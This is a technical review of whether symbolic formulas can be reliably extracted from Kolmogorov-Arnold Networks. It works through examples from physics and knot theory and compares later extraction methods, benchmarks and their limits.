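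Liu and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a hypothetical user, Alice, who has data from exp(sin(πx) + y²) but does not know the formula. She trains a [2,5,1] network with both penalties, and four of the five middle nodes fade. Pruning removes them and leaves a [2,1,1] network whose three curves look like a sine, a parabola and an exponential. She sets each one to the function she recognises, then trains the 12 remaining numbers, four for each connection. The error falls to the limit of the computer's arithmetic, which she takes as proof that she has the right expression. An algebra program then multiplies everything out and prints 1.0 · exp(1.0y² + 1.0 sin(3.14x)).

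The last round of training is a strong check. If Alice had mistaken the sine for a parabola, the error would have stopped falling well before that limit. But the check needs noise-free data. If the measurements are off by 1%, the right formula leaves an error of about 1%, and so does a wrong formula that is close to it.

The four constants are not unique either, but this is harmless because the different fits simplify to the same expression. For example, exp(u − 2) is the same curve as 0.135 · exp(u), and a sine is a shifted cosine.

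Alice is an ideal user with an easy problem. Liu and colleagues report that KANs ranked second to last on GEOBENCH, a benchmark for symbolic regression. They argue that such benchmarks don't measure how well a method lets a person watch the training and step in.

### One function, several readings

A KAN can represent the same function exactly in more than one way. Liu and colleagues trained a [2,5,1] KAN on the product xy, and pruning left two middle nodes, one for x + y and one for x² + y², from which the last layer computes the product. In a KAN they built by hand, they instead used ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)², which also takes two middle nodes. If both inputs are positive, exp(log x + log y) needs only one. A KAN could use any of these three formulas, and none of them looks like multiplication when plotted.

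The range of the input data can determine which formulas can be read off a network. When x and y were both positive, pruning a network trained on x/y left a single middle node, two logarithms and an exponential, which give exp(log x − log y). The logarithms would be undefined for negative inputs, so the network would have to represent the quotient another way.

In the follow-up paper, *KAN 2.0*, Liu and co-authors conceded that the two addition nodes for xy made it "unclear what the network is doing". They added nodes that multiply their incoming values, so a product needs only one such node and two straight-line functions. *SINDy-KANs* (2026), which applies KANs to finding the equations that govern a changing system, uses multiplication nodes for the same reason.

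The formula for adding velocities in special relativity shows how much a reading can depend on the reader. If one velocity is u and another v, both as fractions of the speed of light, they combine to

(u + v) / (1 + uv)

Two velocities of 0.5 give 1/1.25 = 0.8. Liu and colleagues first worked out a KAN for this formula by hand and needed five layers: two to multiply u by v, one to invert 1 + uv, and two more to multiply the result by u + v. The pruned KANs that came out of training had only two. In hindsight, they explain, this was to be expected, because physicists have a quantity called rapidity, the inverse hyperbolic tangent of the velocity, and rapidities simply add:

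(u + v) / (1 + uv) = tanh(artanh u + artanh v)

The rapidity of 0.5 is 0.549, twice that is 1.099, and the hyperbolic tangent of 1.099 is 0.8. A physicist who saw these curves plotted would recognise the use of rapidity, but someone who had never met the concept would see two steep curves feeding an S-shaped one and would have to work out alone that this was the velocity formula. Liu and colleagues are more hopeful and suggest that such a person could discover rapidity from the network.

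Their own results make this less certain. The rapidity formula needs one middle node, but the pruned network they list for this equation has the shape [2,2,1]. The inverse hyperbolic tangent grows without limit as a velocity approaches the speed of light, and a spline on a finite grid cannot match it there. Training may well have produced another two-layer approximation that uses the extra node. The network's test RMSE was about 0.0012, roughly twice that of the best MLP, so it was close to the formula but not exact.

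This equation was one of 27 from Richard Feynman's physics textbooks. On average, KANs and MLPs predicted them about equally well, and the pruned KANs were usually smaller than the ones the researchers built by hand. Liu and colleagues saw a drawback in this, because a network that does a calculation more compactly than a person would can be harder to follow.

Some curves match no function on the software's list. For example, one test function was exp(J₀(20x) + y²), where J₀ is a Bessel function, a wave that dies away slowly. The KAN learned the curve numerically, so a user can still see its shape and might look it up.

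The plots are readable partly because each connection has its own curve. Liu and colleagues also tried networks that keep an MLP's weights and put one learnable spline on each node. These were much harder to interpret on the examples where the KANs had been easy to read. Liu and colleagues conjecture that the weight matrices leave too much freedom, so the splines no longer settle into recognisable shapes. *KAN or MLP* later found that this kind of network matched KANs for accuracy on formulas. The separate curves therefore seem to add little accuracy but may be what makes KANs readable, although the readability comparison rests on looking at a few small plots.

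### The knot network and its rivals

The KAN that predicts a knot's signature has the shape [17,1,14]. It puts each of the 17 known quantities through its own curve and adds the results into a single number. Fourteen output curves then turn that number into a score for each of 14 possible signatures, and the signature with the highest score is the prediction. The network has 31 edge functions with six spline coefficients each, for a total of 186 parameters. It reached an accuracy of 81.6%, compared with the 78.0% DeepMind had reported for its MLP. Liu and colleagues called it remarkable that a KAN could be both more accurate and so much smaller.

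Within days of the paper's release, a group at Georgia Tech showed that the comparison said little about KANs. SHI-Labs' *CompactNet* (2024) took DeepMind's code, changed little besides the size of the network, the random seed and the length of training, and got these results:

| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| KAN, [17,1,14] | about 200 | 81.6% |
| DeepMind's MLP, three hidden layers of 300, as reported | 190,214 | 78% |
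| The same MLP, rerun | 190,214 | 81.4% |
| MLP, two hidden layers of 50 | 4,164 | 87.2% |
| MLP, two hidden layers of 5 | 204 | 82.2% |
| MLP, two hidden layers of 3, other seed and longer training | 122 | 81.6% |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 2, special training method | 78 | 80.9% |

The layer sizes of DeepMind's network give 190,214 parameters, so the KAN paper's figure of 300,000 was an overestimate. The network was also far larger than the task required, and the original comparison mostly reflected that excess size.

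The smallest MLPs needed changes to the default settings. With the default seed and training limit, the network with two layers of 3 units scored only 77.7%, so the 81.6% is a favourable run. The MLP with two layers of 5 units needed no such changes, and it scored slightly higher than the KAN with about as many parameters.

In a note added to their table of results, Liu and colleagues wrote that the Georgia Tech group had reached 80% with an MLP of only 60 parameters, though the smallest network in that group's own list has 78. Liu and colleagues welcomed the result as a sign that many scientific problems need little computing power, whichever network one uses. But when they discuss knots in the peer-reviewed version, they repeat the comparison with DeepMind's MLP and do not mention the small ones.

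Small MLPs predict the signature about as well, so the case for the KAN here depends on what a person can learn from it. The drawing shows which inputs matter without further analysis. The three important ones describe the geometry of the space around the knot. μᵣ and μᵢ are the real and imaginary parts of the meridional translation, a complex number, and λ is the longitudinal translation. DeepMind had ranked μᵢ first. Liu and colleagues disagreed, and to settle the question they trained KANs on single inputs. Accuracy was 65.0% with μᵣ alone and 43.8% with μᵢ alone.

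An MLP with two middle nodes isn't opaque either. It has only 34 weights on its inputs, and anyone can list them by size.

### Formulas for the signature

To get a formula, Liu and colleagues trained new KANs, separate from the network that scored 81.6%, to predict the signature as a number from the three important inputs. The first three KAN formulas in the table came out automatically, and the last two needed help.

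| Origin | Formula | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's mathematicians | λμᵣ / (μᵣ² + μᵢ²) | 83.1% |
| [3,1] KAN | −0.02 sin(4.98μᵢ + 0.85) + 0.08 abs(4.02μᵣ + 6.28) − 0.52 − 0.04 exp(−0.88(1 − 0.45λ)²) | 62.6% |
| [3,1,1] KAN | 0.17 tan(−1.51 + 0.1 exp(−1.43(1 − 0.4μᵢ)²) + 0.09 exp(−0.06(1 − 0.21λ)²) + 1.32 exp(−3.18(1 − 0.43μᵣ)²)) | 71.9% |
| [3,2,1] KAN | several lines of nested exponentials, sines and tangents | 84.0% |
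| [3,2,1] KAN, fitted with a ratio of polynomials | 4.76λμᵣ / (3.09μᵢ + 6.05μᵣ² + 3.54μᵢ²) | 82.8% |
| Two [3,1] KANs, one divided by the other | (2.94 − 2.92(1 − 0.10μᵣ)²) / (0.32(0.18 − μᵣ)² + 5.36(1 − 0.04λ)² + 0.50) | 77.8% |

A patient reader can make sense of the 62.6% formula. Its sine term never adds or subtracts more than 0.02 and its exponential never more than 0.04, so the prediction depends almost entirely on μᵣ and changes linearly with it on either side of a kink. The formula is easy to read because it is a plain sum, but that is also why it performs poorly. The mathematicians' formula multiplies λ by μᵣ, which no sum of one-variable functions can do. The 71.9% formula is also short enough to follow, but it is hard to say what anyone could learn about knots from a tangent of three bell curves.

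The predictions of the 84.0% formula have a squared correlation of 0.997 with those of the mathematicians' formula, so the two are almost the same function. The network had learned the right, simple relationship, but the extracted formula expressed it in an unrecognisable form.

One term in the formula, tan(0.03λ − 6.59), suggests how this happens. The tangent repeats every π, so this equals tan(0.03λ − 0.31), which is almost a straight line for λ between 0 and 20. A tangent with four adjustable constants can approximate a line and also fit any slight bend in the learned curve, so software that picks the best-fitting function will tend to select it over the line a person would have chosen.

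Liu and colleagues acknowledge that KANs need more guidance to reach something like the mathematicians' formula. For the 82.8% version, they assumed that the answer was one polynomial divided by another and fitted that ratio to the trained [3,2,1] network. Dividing top and bottom by 4.76 gives λμᵣ / (0.65μᵢ + 1.27μᵣ² + 0.74μᵢ²), which has the right numerator, both of the right squares in the denominator and one extra term, 0.65μᵢ. This is close enough for a mathematician to work with. But the assumption already contains the form of the known answer, and researchers who had never seen DeepMind's formula would have had no particular reason to choose it. They could also have fitted the same ratio directly to the knot data, without a KAN.

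The 77.8% formula came from a milder assumption, that the answer is a quotient. The researchers trained one KAN for the numerator and one for the denominator and divided them by hand. Multiplied out, the numerator is 0.02 + 0.58μᵣ − 0.03μᵣ², which is close to a constant times μᵣ when μᵣ is small. The denominator shrinks as λ grows towards 25. The signature therefore rises with μᵣ and λ, as it does in the mathematicians' formula. The formula leaves out μᵢ, although the KANs had it as an input. It is readable and somewhat surprising, but it loses about five percentage points of accuracy, which Liu and colleagues consider a small sacrifice.

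### Searching without a target

DeepMind's team had decided in advance to predict the signature. Liu and colleagues also wanted to look for relations among the quantities without choosing a target. The 18 quantities, including the signature, can be divided into inputs and outputs in 262,142 ways, so trying each one was impractical. Instead, they trained a KAN to tell real knots from fake ones. They made the fakes by shuffling each quantity separately across the dataset, which keeps its overall distribution but destroys its links to the others.

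The network had the shape [18,1,1], and they fixed its last curve as a narrow bell with its peak at zero. To score a real knot as real, the network has to make the sum at the middle node close to zero. A successful network therefore contains a relation of the form

g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + g₁₈(x₁₈) = 0

and the penalties push most of the curves towards nothing, so that only the related quantities remain.

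One random start revealed the first of two relations hidden in an invented dataset, and a different start revealed the second. For the knots, the researchers trained 200 networks, from 100 random starts at each of two penalty strengths, and the results fell into three groups. One group linked the signature to μᵣ and λ, a link DeepMind had already found. Another gave the product rule for the cusp volume, which is true by definition. In the third, the curves for the real part of the short geodesic and for the injectivity radius had the same shape with opposite signs. That suggested a linear relation, and a scatter plot showed that the real part is at most twice the radius, a bound mathematicians already knew.

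Liu and colleagues wrote, "We have not discovered anything new yet." Their method can find only relations that can be written as a single sum, and they had kept the network shallow so that they could read it. They expect deeper KANs to find more relations, but deeper networks would be harder to read.

### Localization in quasiperiodic models

The physics example concerns electrons in disordered materials. In a perfect crystal, an electron's wave spreads through the whole material, and the material conducts. Enough disorder can trap the wave in one place, an effect called Anderson localization. Some systems have both trapped and spread-out states, separated by a boundary in energy called the mobility edge. Physicists often study this in simple one-dimensional models with quasiperiodic disorder, meaning a wave-like potential along a row of sites whose period is an irrational multiple of the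 spacing between them. They have derived the mobility edge exactly for several of these models, so a KAN's answer can be checked against the known formula.

Liu and colleagues simulated the data by drawing a model's parameters at random and calculating its energy states. They measured how far each state spreads with a number that is 0 for a state on a single site and 1 for a state spread evenly over all sites. The KAN then had to classify states as trapped or spread out, and the mobility edge is where its classification changes.

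In the simplest case, the mosaic model, she assumes that the edge has the form λ = h(E), where E is the energy and λ is now the strength of the potential. She fixes the curve for λ as a straight line and the last curve as the usual S-shape for yes-or-no questions. That leaves only h to learn, and the learned curve matched the known edges well. The plot is readable because she already knew what form the answer would take.

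Networks trained on two harder models yielded formulas. In the generalized Aubry–André model, α controls the shape of the potential. In the modified Aubry–André model, p sets how quickly the coupling between sites weakens with distance.

| Model and method | Mobility edge | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Generalized, known formula | αE + 2λ − 2 = 0 | 99.2% |
| Generalized, lines and parabolas only | 1.52E² + 21.06αE + 0.66E + 3.55α² + 0.91α + 45.13λ − 54.45 = 0 | 99.0% |
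| Modified, known formula | E + exp(p) − λ cosh(p) = 0 | 98.6% |
| Modified, fully automatic | nested sine, arctangents, hyperbolic tangent and exponential | 97.1% |
| Modified, automatic after pruning | nested in much the same way | 97.7% |
| Modified, some curves set by hand | shorter, with sines, arctangent and hyperbolic tangent | 97.7% |
| Modified, curves for p set to cosh | 6.92E − 6.23(−0.92λ − 1)² + 2572.45(−0.05λ + 0.95 cosh(0.11p + 0.4) − 1)² − 12.96 cosh²(0.53p + 0.16) + 19.89 = 0 | 96.6% |
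| Modified, curves for p set to parabolas | 7.25E − 8.81(−0.83λ − 1)² − 4.08(−p − 0.04)² + 12.71(−0.71λ + (0.3p + 1)² − 0.86)² + 10.29 = 0 | 95.4% |

These figures come from the paper's tables. Its main text gives 98.9% for the second row and 96.9% for the cosh version, but neither difference affects the argument.

For the generalized model, Alice trains a [4,2,1,1] KAN to 98.7% accuracy. She notices that the network doesn't use one input, the starting phase of the potential, and that almost all the other curves look like lines or parabolas. When she restricts the software to lines and parabolas, the accuracy goes up slightly. In the peer-reviewed version, Liu and colleagues strike out four terms of the resulting formula, calling such errors negligible. The remaining formula, 21.06αE + 45.13λ − 54.45 = 0, has the same form as the known one.

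The constants are further off than this suggests. At α = 0 the known edge is at λ = 1 for every energy, but the shortened formula puts it at 54.45/45.13, or 1.21. Restoring the two energy terms that were struck out moves the edge at E = 2 back to 1.04, which removes most of the error. Liu and colleagues suggest that Alice might also round the coefficients to small integers, but the result depends on how she scales the equation first. Dividing by 21.06 gives αE + 2.14λ − 2.59, which rounds to the incorrect αE + 2λ − 3. Dividing so that λ has the coefficient 2 gives 0.93αE + 2λ − 2.41, which rounds to the correct αE + 2λ − 2. She couldn't tell which was right without already knowing the answer.

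On the modified model, a [4,2,1,1] KAN reached only about 75% accuracy, so Alice moved to [4,3,1,1] and got 98.4%, nearly as good as the known formula. Pruning then removed one node and left accuracy at 97.7%. The pruned network has the same shape as the first one, so the small network could represent a good solution, but training found it only by starting from a larger one. A user who had stopped at the first attempt would have misjudged how complicated the problem was.

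From there Alice trades accuracy for simplicity. The fully automatic formula is too complicated to read. Each time she fixes more curves by hand, the formula gets shorter, and the version that contains only squares is about two percentage points less accurate than the pruned network. Liu and colleagues describe this as a knob that the user can turn, and it is an advantage over a search that returns one formula or none. But even the shortest formula does not look like the known one. The mobility edge contains the product λ cosh(p), and these KANs could combine variables only by adding, so in the cosh version the product is inside the square of a sum and appears when one expands the square.

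Of the last two versions, Alice picks cosh over the parabola only if she already suspects it, and doing so improves accuracy by 1.2 percentage points. The two curves are hard to tell apart on a plot. At p = 1, cosh(p) is 1.54 and the parabola 1 + p²/2 is 1.50, while at p = 2 they are 3.76 and 3. A student whose data stopped near p = 1 would have almost no basis for choosing between them.

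## How reliably the formulas are recovered

Liu and colleagues showed that a person can extract a formula from a trained KAN, though on the knot and localization problems the person sometimes had to know the answer already. They chose the problems and worked through them one at a time, so their results don't show how often the method succeeds. Later researchers have tested the method on sets of problems and tried to fix it.

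### What a fair test needs

In a fair test, researchers generate data from a formula that they don't give to the method. Some of the data should be noisy, because real measurements are noisy and because noise keeps even the right expression from reaching the near-zero error that convinced Alice she had found it.

The test also needs several random starts, because different starts can produce different formulas. *KAN 2.0* gives the example of relativistic mass, m₀/√(1 − v²/c²). Besides m₀, v and c, the network received two quantities that physicists often use, β = v/c and γ = 1/√(1 − β²), which reduce the formula to m₀γ. One random start found m₀γ, with two connections and a loss of about 10⁻⁶. Another also kept β, needed three connections and only reached a loss of 10⁻⁴. At low speeds γ is close to 1 + β²/2, so β can partly replace it.

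The list of permitted functions should be fixed before anyone sees the results. Otherwise the user can supply part of the answer, as Alice did when she chose the curves in the localization problems.

The test should also count exact recoveries separately from good fits, which requires a rule for when two formulas are the same. For example, exp(2 log x) and x² are the same function for positive x, but comparing the written expressions would miss this. Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues (2026) note in *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* that without such a rule "correct recovery" has no single meaning. One workable rule is to subtract the extracted formula from the true one and check whether a computer algebra program can simplify the difference to zero.

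### Why good fits can add up to a wrong formula

The standard software takes one connection at a time and picks the named function that best fits its curve. According to Sovrano and colleagues, this is fragile partly because several functions can fit the same curve, as cosh and a parabola nearly did in the localization problem. Suppose a connection has learned x² for inputs between −2 and 2. On that range, 200 − 200 cos(0.1x) differs from x² by at most 0.014, giving 0.9992 at x = 1 and 3.987 at x = 2. A trained spline can easily have errors of that size, and they could make the cosine fit better. But at x = 30, far outside the data, x² is 900 and the cosine function is about 398.

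Replacing curves with named functions also adds errors that later layers magnify, just as they magnify the errors of splines. For example, a KAN can multiply two positive numbers by computing exp(log x + log y). If the inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 5, and the named functions that replace the two logarithms have a typical error of 0.05, each has an R² of about 0.987, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. When both errors have the same sign, the sum is off by 0.1, and the exponential turns this into an error of about 10% in the product. The software checks each curve separately, so it does not measure the error in the product.

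Sometimes no single function on the list is right. In *KAN 2.0*, Liu and co-authors trained networks to learn the Lagrangian of a moving object, an expression made from its kinetic and potential energy that determines how it moves. For a pendulum, the software correctly ranked a square first for the kinetic part and a cosine first for the potential part. For a particle moving near the speed of light, the kinetic part is 1/√(1 − v²) − 1, with v as a fraction of the speed of light. This is one smooth curve, but writing it takes two steps, a square followed by an inverse square root. The search covered only simple functions and failed. The researchers themselves then supplied the guess that the first step was a square, which is reasonable for a physicist, and trained a small [1,1,1] KAN to learn the second step.

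### Trying each function inside the network

Sovrano and colleagues changed how the software chooses a function for each connection. Their method takes the most important connection that still has a spline, tries each candidate function there, briefly retrains the whole network each time, and measures the error of the final output. It keeps the function with the lowest error and moves on to the next connection. It can therefore reject a function that fits the connection's curve well but disturbs the rest of the network.

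The researchers compared this procedure with the standard one on ten of Feynman's physics equations from SRBench, a widely used benchmark for symbolic regression. The library had 25 functions, and the networks had one middle layer with two multiplication nodes and 5 to 100 addition nodes. For each equation, the researchers varied the width, the penalty strength and the number of pruning rounds, one at a time, and took the median of the mean squared errors on test data. They ran both procedures on spline KANs and on FastKAN, the version with Gaussian bumps.

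| Equation | Standard procedure on a spline KAN | Lowest median of all methods | Method with the lowest median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction force, μN | 9.49 | 0.0212 | whole-network choice, FastKAN |
| Kinetic energy, ½m(u² + v² + w²) | 69.4 | 0.643 | whole-network choice, splines |
| Gravity between two bodies | 0.0992 | 0.000248 | whole-network choice, splines |
| Relativistic mass | 0.0736 | 0.00134 | whole-network choice, FastKAN |
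| Bohr magneton, qh/(4πm) | 0.000217 | 0.0000305 | standard procedure, FastKAN |
| Electric field of a dipole | 0.00258 | 0.00223 | standard procedure, FastKAN |

Choosing functions inside the whole network gave the lowest median error on seven of the ten equations. On the other three, the standard procedure did best when it started from FastKAN, although none of the differences on the dipole field was statistically significant. The standard procedure also gave erratic results on spline KANs. Over three random starts with identical settings, its mean squared error on the friction law averaged 107, with a standard deviation of 143.

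The friction law is a product of two inputs, so one multiplication node with straight-line curves can represent it exactly. The data had no added noise, so the right formula with well-trained constants would have an error close to zero. Even the best median error, 0.0212, suggests that the typical run either chose other functions or stopped before its constants had settled. Sovrano and colleagues do not report how many runs recovered the true equation. Their main measure is the test error, which they acknowledge is not enough to judge an explanation.

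The comparison also gave the new method more computation. Testing 25 functions for 100 training steps each takes 2,500 steps per connection, whereas training the network took roughly 1,000 steps in all. A version meant to reduce this computation starts every connection as a mixture of all 25 functions and gradually narrows the choice during training. It was faster in principle, but at the standard settings it produced no successful run on two of the ten equations, probably because pruning removed useful connections before the mixtures had settled.

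The baseline may have been weaker than the software people normally use, because the researchers switched off an option that favors simpler functions when several fit about equally well. They argued that hand-assigned simplicity scores could decide near-ties for the wrong reasons, but such a score would have selected the right function in the example of the square and the cosine.

### Learning the right shape

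Better selection cannot help much if training has spread one function over several curves. *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* shows this with sin(x + y²), which needs at most three simple curves and a straight line. An ordinary [2,2,1,1] KAN fitted the data fairly well, but none of its curves looked like a sine or a square. With gates that could switch off individual connections, the first layer came to resemble x and y², but the sine was still split between the other two layers.

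The network also needed a way to choose its depth. The researchers tried adding connections that skip layers, and adding an output after each layer so that training could select one. Either addition, combined with the gates, let training find a suitable depth. The researchers then tested every combination on ten short formulas from the Nguyen benchmark, such as x³ + x² + x. Gates alone made the networks smaller but less accurate than an ordinary KAN on all ten. Adding a choice of depth generally made them smaller and more accurate.

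The method also worked on some measured data. On a dataset of concrete strength, one version had an RMSE of 4.87 megapascals with 64 connections, while the ordinary KAN had 4.91 with 351. But the gated networks lost accuracy on a simulated food chain, sometimes a lot. The paper reports connection counts and errors, and leaves the extraction of formulas to future work.

### Training with named functions

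Bagrow and Bongard (2026), in *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, put the named functions into the network from the start. Each edge function in their S2KAN is a weighted sum of candidates such as sin x, 1/x and log|x|, together with waves or polynomials and an ordinary spline. Every candidate has a gate, and the loss includes a penalty for each open gate. The penalty for a spline counts all its coefficients, so training tends to keep the spline only where the named functions do not fit well enough.

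They also proposed a measure called symbolic fidelity, the share of a network's active curves that a short formula can match. A curve passes if a sum of at most J named functions fits it with an error of at most ε times the curve's standard deviation. Their tolerance of ε = 0.01 corresponds to an R² of at least 0.9999, and their looser tolerance of ε = 0.1 corresponds to at least 0.99.

The results for ordinary KANs are the most direct evidence that accuracy does not make a network readable. Bagrow and Bongard trained networks of three shapes on each of the ten Nguyen formulas, which are simple, with ten random starts for each. The ordinary KANs had a median error below 1% of the target's standard deviation in 29 of the 30 combinations of shape and formula. Yet in a typical run of the networks with one middle layer of three nodes, only 17% of the curves matched a two-term formula within the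 strict tolerance.

S2KAN raised that share to 100%, but it met the error threshold in only 23 of the 30 cases. On sin(x²)cos(x) − 1, in the network with a multiplication node, its median R² was 0.80, even though every curve matched a two-term formula in a typical run. Fidelity describes single curves, and Bagrow and Bongard point out that even a network with perfect fidelity can produce a cumbersome overall expression. The measure may also favour S2KAN, since it trains with some of the functions used to judge the curves.

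On four real datasets, S2KAN was about as accurate as an ordinary KAN and much easier to convert into symbolic formulas. The last column gives the share of curves that a single named function matches within the strict tolerance.

| Data | R², KAN | R², S2KAN | Active curves, KAN | Active curves, S2KAN | Curves matching one function, KAN and S2KAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise from an aircraft wing section | 0.911 | 0.912 | 30 | 26 | 10.5% and 22.4% |
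| Concrete strength | 0.915 | 0.894 | 448 | 61 | 0% and 77.8% |
| Power plant output | 0.932 | 0.937 | 25 | 16 | 0% and 35.5% |
| Superconductor temperature | 0.696 | 0.682 | 30 | 16 | 0% and 19.4% |

Nobody knows the true formula for these datasets, so Bagrow and Bongard checked whether the models' predictions were plausible. Concrete normally gets stronger as it ages. The ordinary KAN predicted that 63.5% of the recipes would lose more than one megapascal of strength at some age, compared with 8.8% for S2KAN, even though S2KAN had the larger test error. The two networks also differed in their loss functions and penalties, so the named functions may not be the cause of this difference.

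The concrete model also shows that a named function can mislead. In one trained network, the part that contributed most to the effect of age consisted of a straight line and two waves applied to the logarithm of age. The waves only bend the curve, which rises steadily and flattens out over the range of the data, so they do not mean that concrete strength oscillates. Beyond that range, the curve is not guaranteed to keep rising.

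In a simulation of a three-species food chain, the strongest penalty made the curves easiest to name but the dynamics less accurate. The food chain is chaotic, with a largest Lyapunov exponent (the rate at which nearby states drift apart) of 0.00814. The S2KANs with the strongest penalty had a median exponent of about zero, so the typical model was no longer chaotic. Its one-step errors were also about five times those of the ordinary KAN.

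In *Symbolic—KAN* (Faroughi, Mostajeran and colleagues, 2026), each unit computes several weighted sums of its inputs and applies a mixture of named functions to each. By the end of training, each unit must use only one sum and one function. The network is closer to an MLP with selectable activation functions than to a KAN, because it has no separate curve on each connection.

The network recovered x² from 250 points, using a linear function followed by a square, and its predictions stayed close to the parabola beyond the range of the data. On sin(3x)/(1 + x²) + 0.4 cos(5x), it selected sines, a cosine, a square and the function 1/(1 + x²). Most of these occur in the target, but the network combined them differently, in three layers, with a relative error of 0.8%. Faroughi and colleagues suggest using such a network to choose candidate functions for another equation-finding method, which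 is a more modest use than reading the formula directly from the network.

In a test with the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard model of self-sustaining oscillations, the researchers gave the network the form of the equation and used it to estimate the three constants. With 100 data points over 20 units of time, it estimated the damping constant as 0.0099, against a true value of 0.01. Over 50 units, the estimate was 0.0093. The network selected sines, cosines and straight lines, which describe the oscillating solution but do not reveal the equation. The researchers had supplied the equation's unusual term, x^2.15.

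The last test problem had the solution sin(πx) sinh(πy). The network had four layers of up to six units each and mostly used sines, cosines and their hyperbolic counterparts. Its error was 59% below that of a standard MLP-based solver, but writing the network out as a formula would still give four layers of nested functions instead of a product of two.

### Finding the family but not the formula

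In *Holomorphic Neural ODEs with Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks for Interpretable Discovery of Complex Dynamics*, Karn and Kumar (May 2026) trained a [2,5,2] KAN on six systems in which a complex number z = x + iy changes at a rate f(z). The network received x and y and predicted the real and imaginary parts of f, which was z², z³, eᶻ, sin z, cos z or z·eᶻ, plus a constant. After training, the software compared each learned curve with eight candidate functions and named the system after the dominant ones. Karn and Kumar reported that it named the right family for all six systems.

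Identifying the function family recovers only part of the formula. For z² + c, the real part is x² − y² plus a constant, and the imaginary part is 2xy plus another constant. Finding squares among the curves identifies the system as quadratic, but the reader still has to work out how an additive network combines them into 2xy. For eᶻ, the real part is eˣ cos y, so calling it "exponential" leaves out the cosine. The real part of cos z is cos x cosh y, and the library did not contain cosh.

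The named functions fit the curves with an R² of 0.905 to 0.989. All six values are below 0.99, which corresponds to the looser of Bagrow and Bongard's tolerances, so the named functions only approximate the curves. The networks themselves were fairly accurate, with an R² above 0.95 on every system, but an MLP with 16 times as many parameters was more accurate on all six.

The network failed on a seventh system, the flow of a fluid around a cylinder, whose true function contains a 1/z term that grows without limit near the centre. The KAN's R² was only 0.333, but the software still classified the function as polynomial. Karn and Kumar take this as a sign that the network had partly captured the structure. But the procedure always picks the best of eight candidate families, even when the model is bad, so the label alone is weak evidence.

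Their choice of grid size traded accuracy for readability. On z² + c, a grid of three intervals gave a mean squared error of 0.009, compared with 0.075 for a grid of five. They kept five as their default because with three intervals the curves were too coarse for the software to identify exponentials and waves reliably.

The six tests used a single random start, one value of the constant c and data computed from the exact equations. A second random start could give different curves, as it did for the relativistic mass example in *KAN 2.0*, so six successes from single runs don't establish how reliable the method is.

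### Noise and many inputs

Karn and Kumar tested their network with noisy training data. With 10% noise on z² + c, the KAN's mean squared error rose 4%, from 0.075 to 0.078, while the MLP's rose about 15-fold, from 0.002 to 0.024. They concluded that the KAN was far more resistant to noise, but the MLP trained on noisy data still had about a third of the error of the KAN trained on clean data. The KAN's error was already so large that noise added little to it. They also gave the KAN an extra penalty based on a law that complex functions of this kind obey, which may account for part of its stability. They measured prediction error but did not repeat the search for formulas on the noisy data.

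The survey in *Exploring Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Interpretable Time Series Classification* describes KANs as highly sensitive to noise and mentions attempts to compensate by taking more samples or filtering the data first. This fits Wang and colleagues' suggestion that KANs are prone to fit noise. Noise should hurt formula extraction even more than prediction. In the example of x² and the cosine, the two functions differ by at most 0.014, while a 1% error in a measurement of 4 is 0.04. Telling the functions apart would take many measurements near the edges of the range.

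Sovrano and colleagues list heavy noise, sparse observations and high-dimensional inputs among the conditions they did not cover. The concrete data, with 13 inputs, came closest to a high-dimensional test. S2KAN reduced the network from 448 curves to 61, which is still a lot to read, and the data had no known formula to recover.

With many inputs, a KAN may be more useful for finding which ones matter than for recovering the formula. The original software scored each connection by its magnitude, which can be large even if later layers don't use the connection. *KAN 2.0* replaced this with a score that starts at the output and works backwards, dividing each node's importance among the connections that feed it. For (x₁² + x₂²)² + (x₃² + x₄²)², where all four inputs matter equally, the new method gave them equal scores and the old one did not. The paper's other example is a function of 100 inputs,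 Σ xᵢ²/2ⁱ, in which each input has half the weight of the one before. Keeping only the five highest-scoring inputs leaves a small, readable network that covers 97% of the total weight but omits the other 95 terms.

### KANs and dedicated symbolic regression

None of these experiments ran a dedicated symbolic regression program on the same data. Sovrano and colleagues took their equations from SRBench but compared five ways of getting a formula from a KAN. Bagrow and Bongard include PySR, a widely used program that evolves formulas, in a table of features but not in their experiments. Faroughi and colleagues compared their network with other neural networks, and Karn and Kumar compared theirs with an MLP. The only head-to-head ranking covered so far is therefore the GEOBENCH result, where KANs came second to last.

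Liu and colleagues replied that symbolic regression tends to fail outright, whereas a KAN that gives no formula still leaves curves that a person can work with. S2KAN provides some support for this. In one experiment, Bagrow and Bongard trained it on sin(x)/x after removing 1/x from its list of functions. In three of five random starts, a spline learned the missing 1/x almost exactly, and fitting other functions to that spline could then identify it. A search limited to addition, multiplication and the same list of functions could not have produced 1/x. However, the splines of an ordinary KAN never learned 1/x in that experiment, so the advantage that Liu and colleagues claimed for KANs in general appeared only after the training had been changed.

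The reply also understates what symbolic regression returns. PySR keeps the best formula it has found at each level of complexity, so a search that misses the exact formula can still return a short approximation. Networks other than KANs can also provide partial knowledge. *KAN 2.0* includes a tool that uses a model's derivatives to work out which inputs combine first, and draws the result as a tree. For the function with four squared inputs and for sin(x₁)/√(x₂² + x₃²), the tool produced the correct tree from both a KAN and an MLP once they had trained for long enough. Its results can vary with the random start, and it needs smooth models because derivatives magnify small ripples.

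When a problem has several correct answers, variation between random starts can be useful. An object on a two-dimensional spring has three well-known quantities that never change as it moves: its energy along each axis and its angular momentum. Liu and co-authors trained three KANs from different random starts to find a conserved quantity, and each found a different one. A test that counted only recoveries of one chosen formula would have recorded one success out of three.

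### Can other people read the diagrams?

Whether KANs are readable depends partly on whether people can understand them, but the experiments on formula extraction measured only errors, numbers of connections and how well the learned functions fit named ones. In these papers, researchers interpreted networks they had trained themselves, usually on formulas they already knew. The original paper also describes a hypothetical user, Alice, reading the networks.

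*Exploring Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks for Interpretable Time Series Classification* tested interpretability on real data by comparing the inputs that a KAN marks as important with those picked out by SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. Agreement between the two suggests that the KAN's importance scores are sensible. But SHAP works on any model, including an MLP, so the comparison does not show that a KAN provides information that readers could not get elsewhere.

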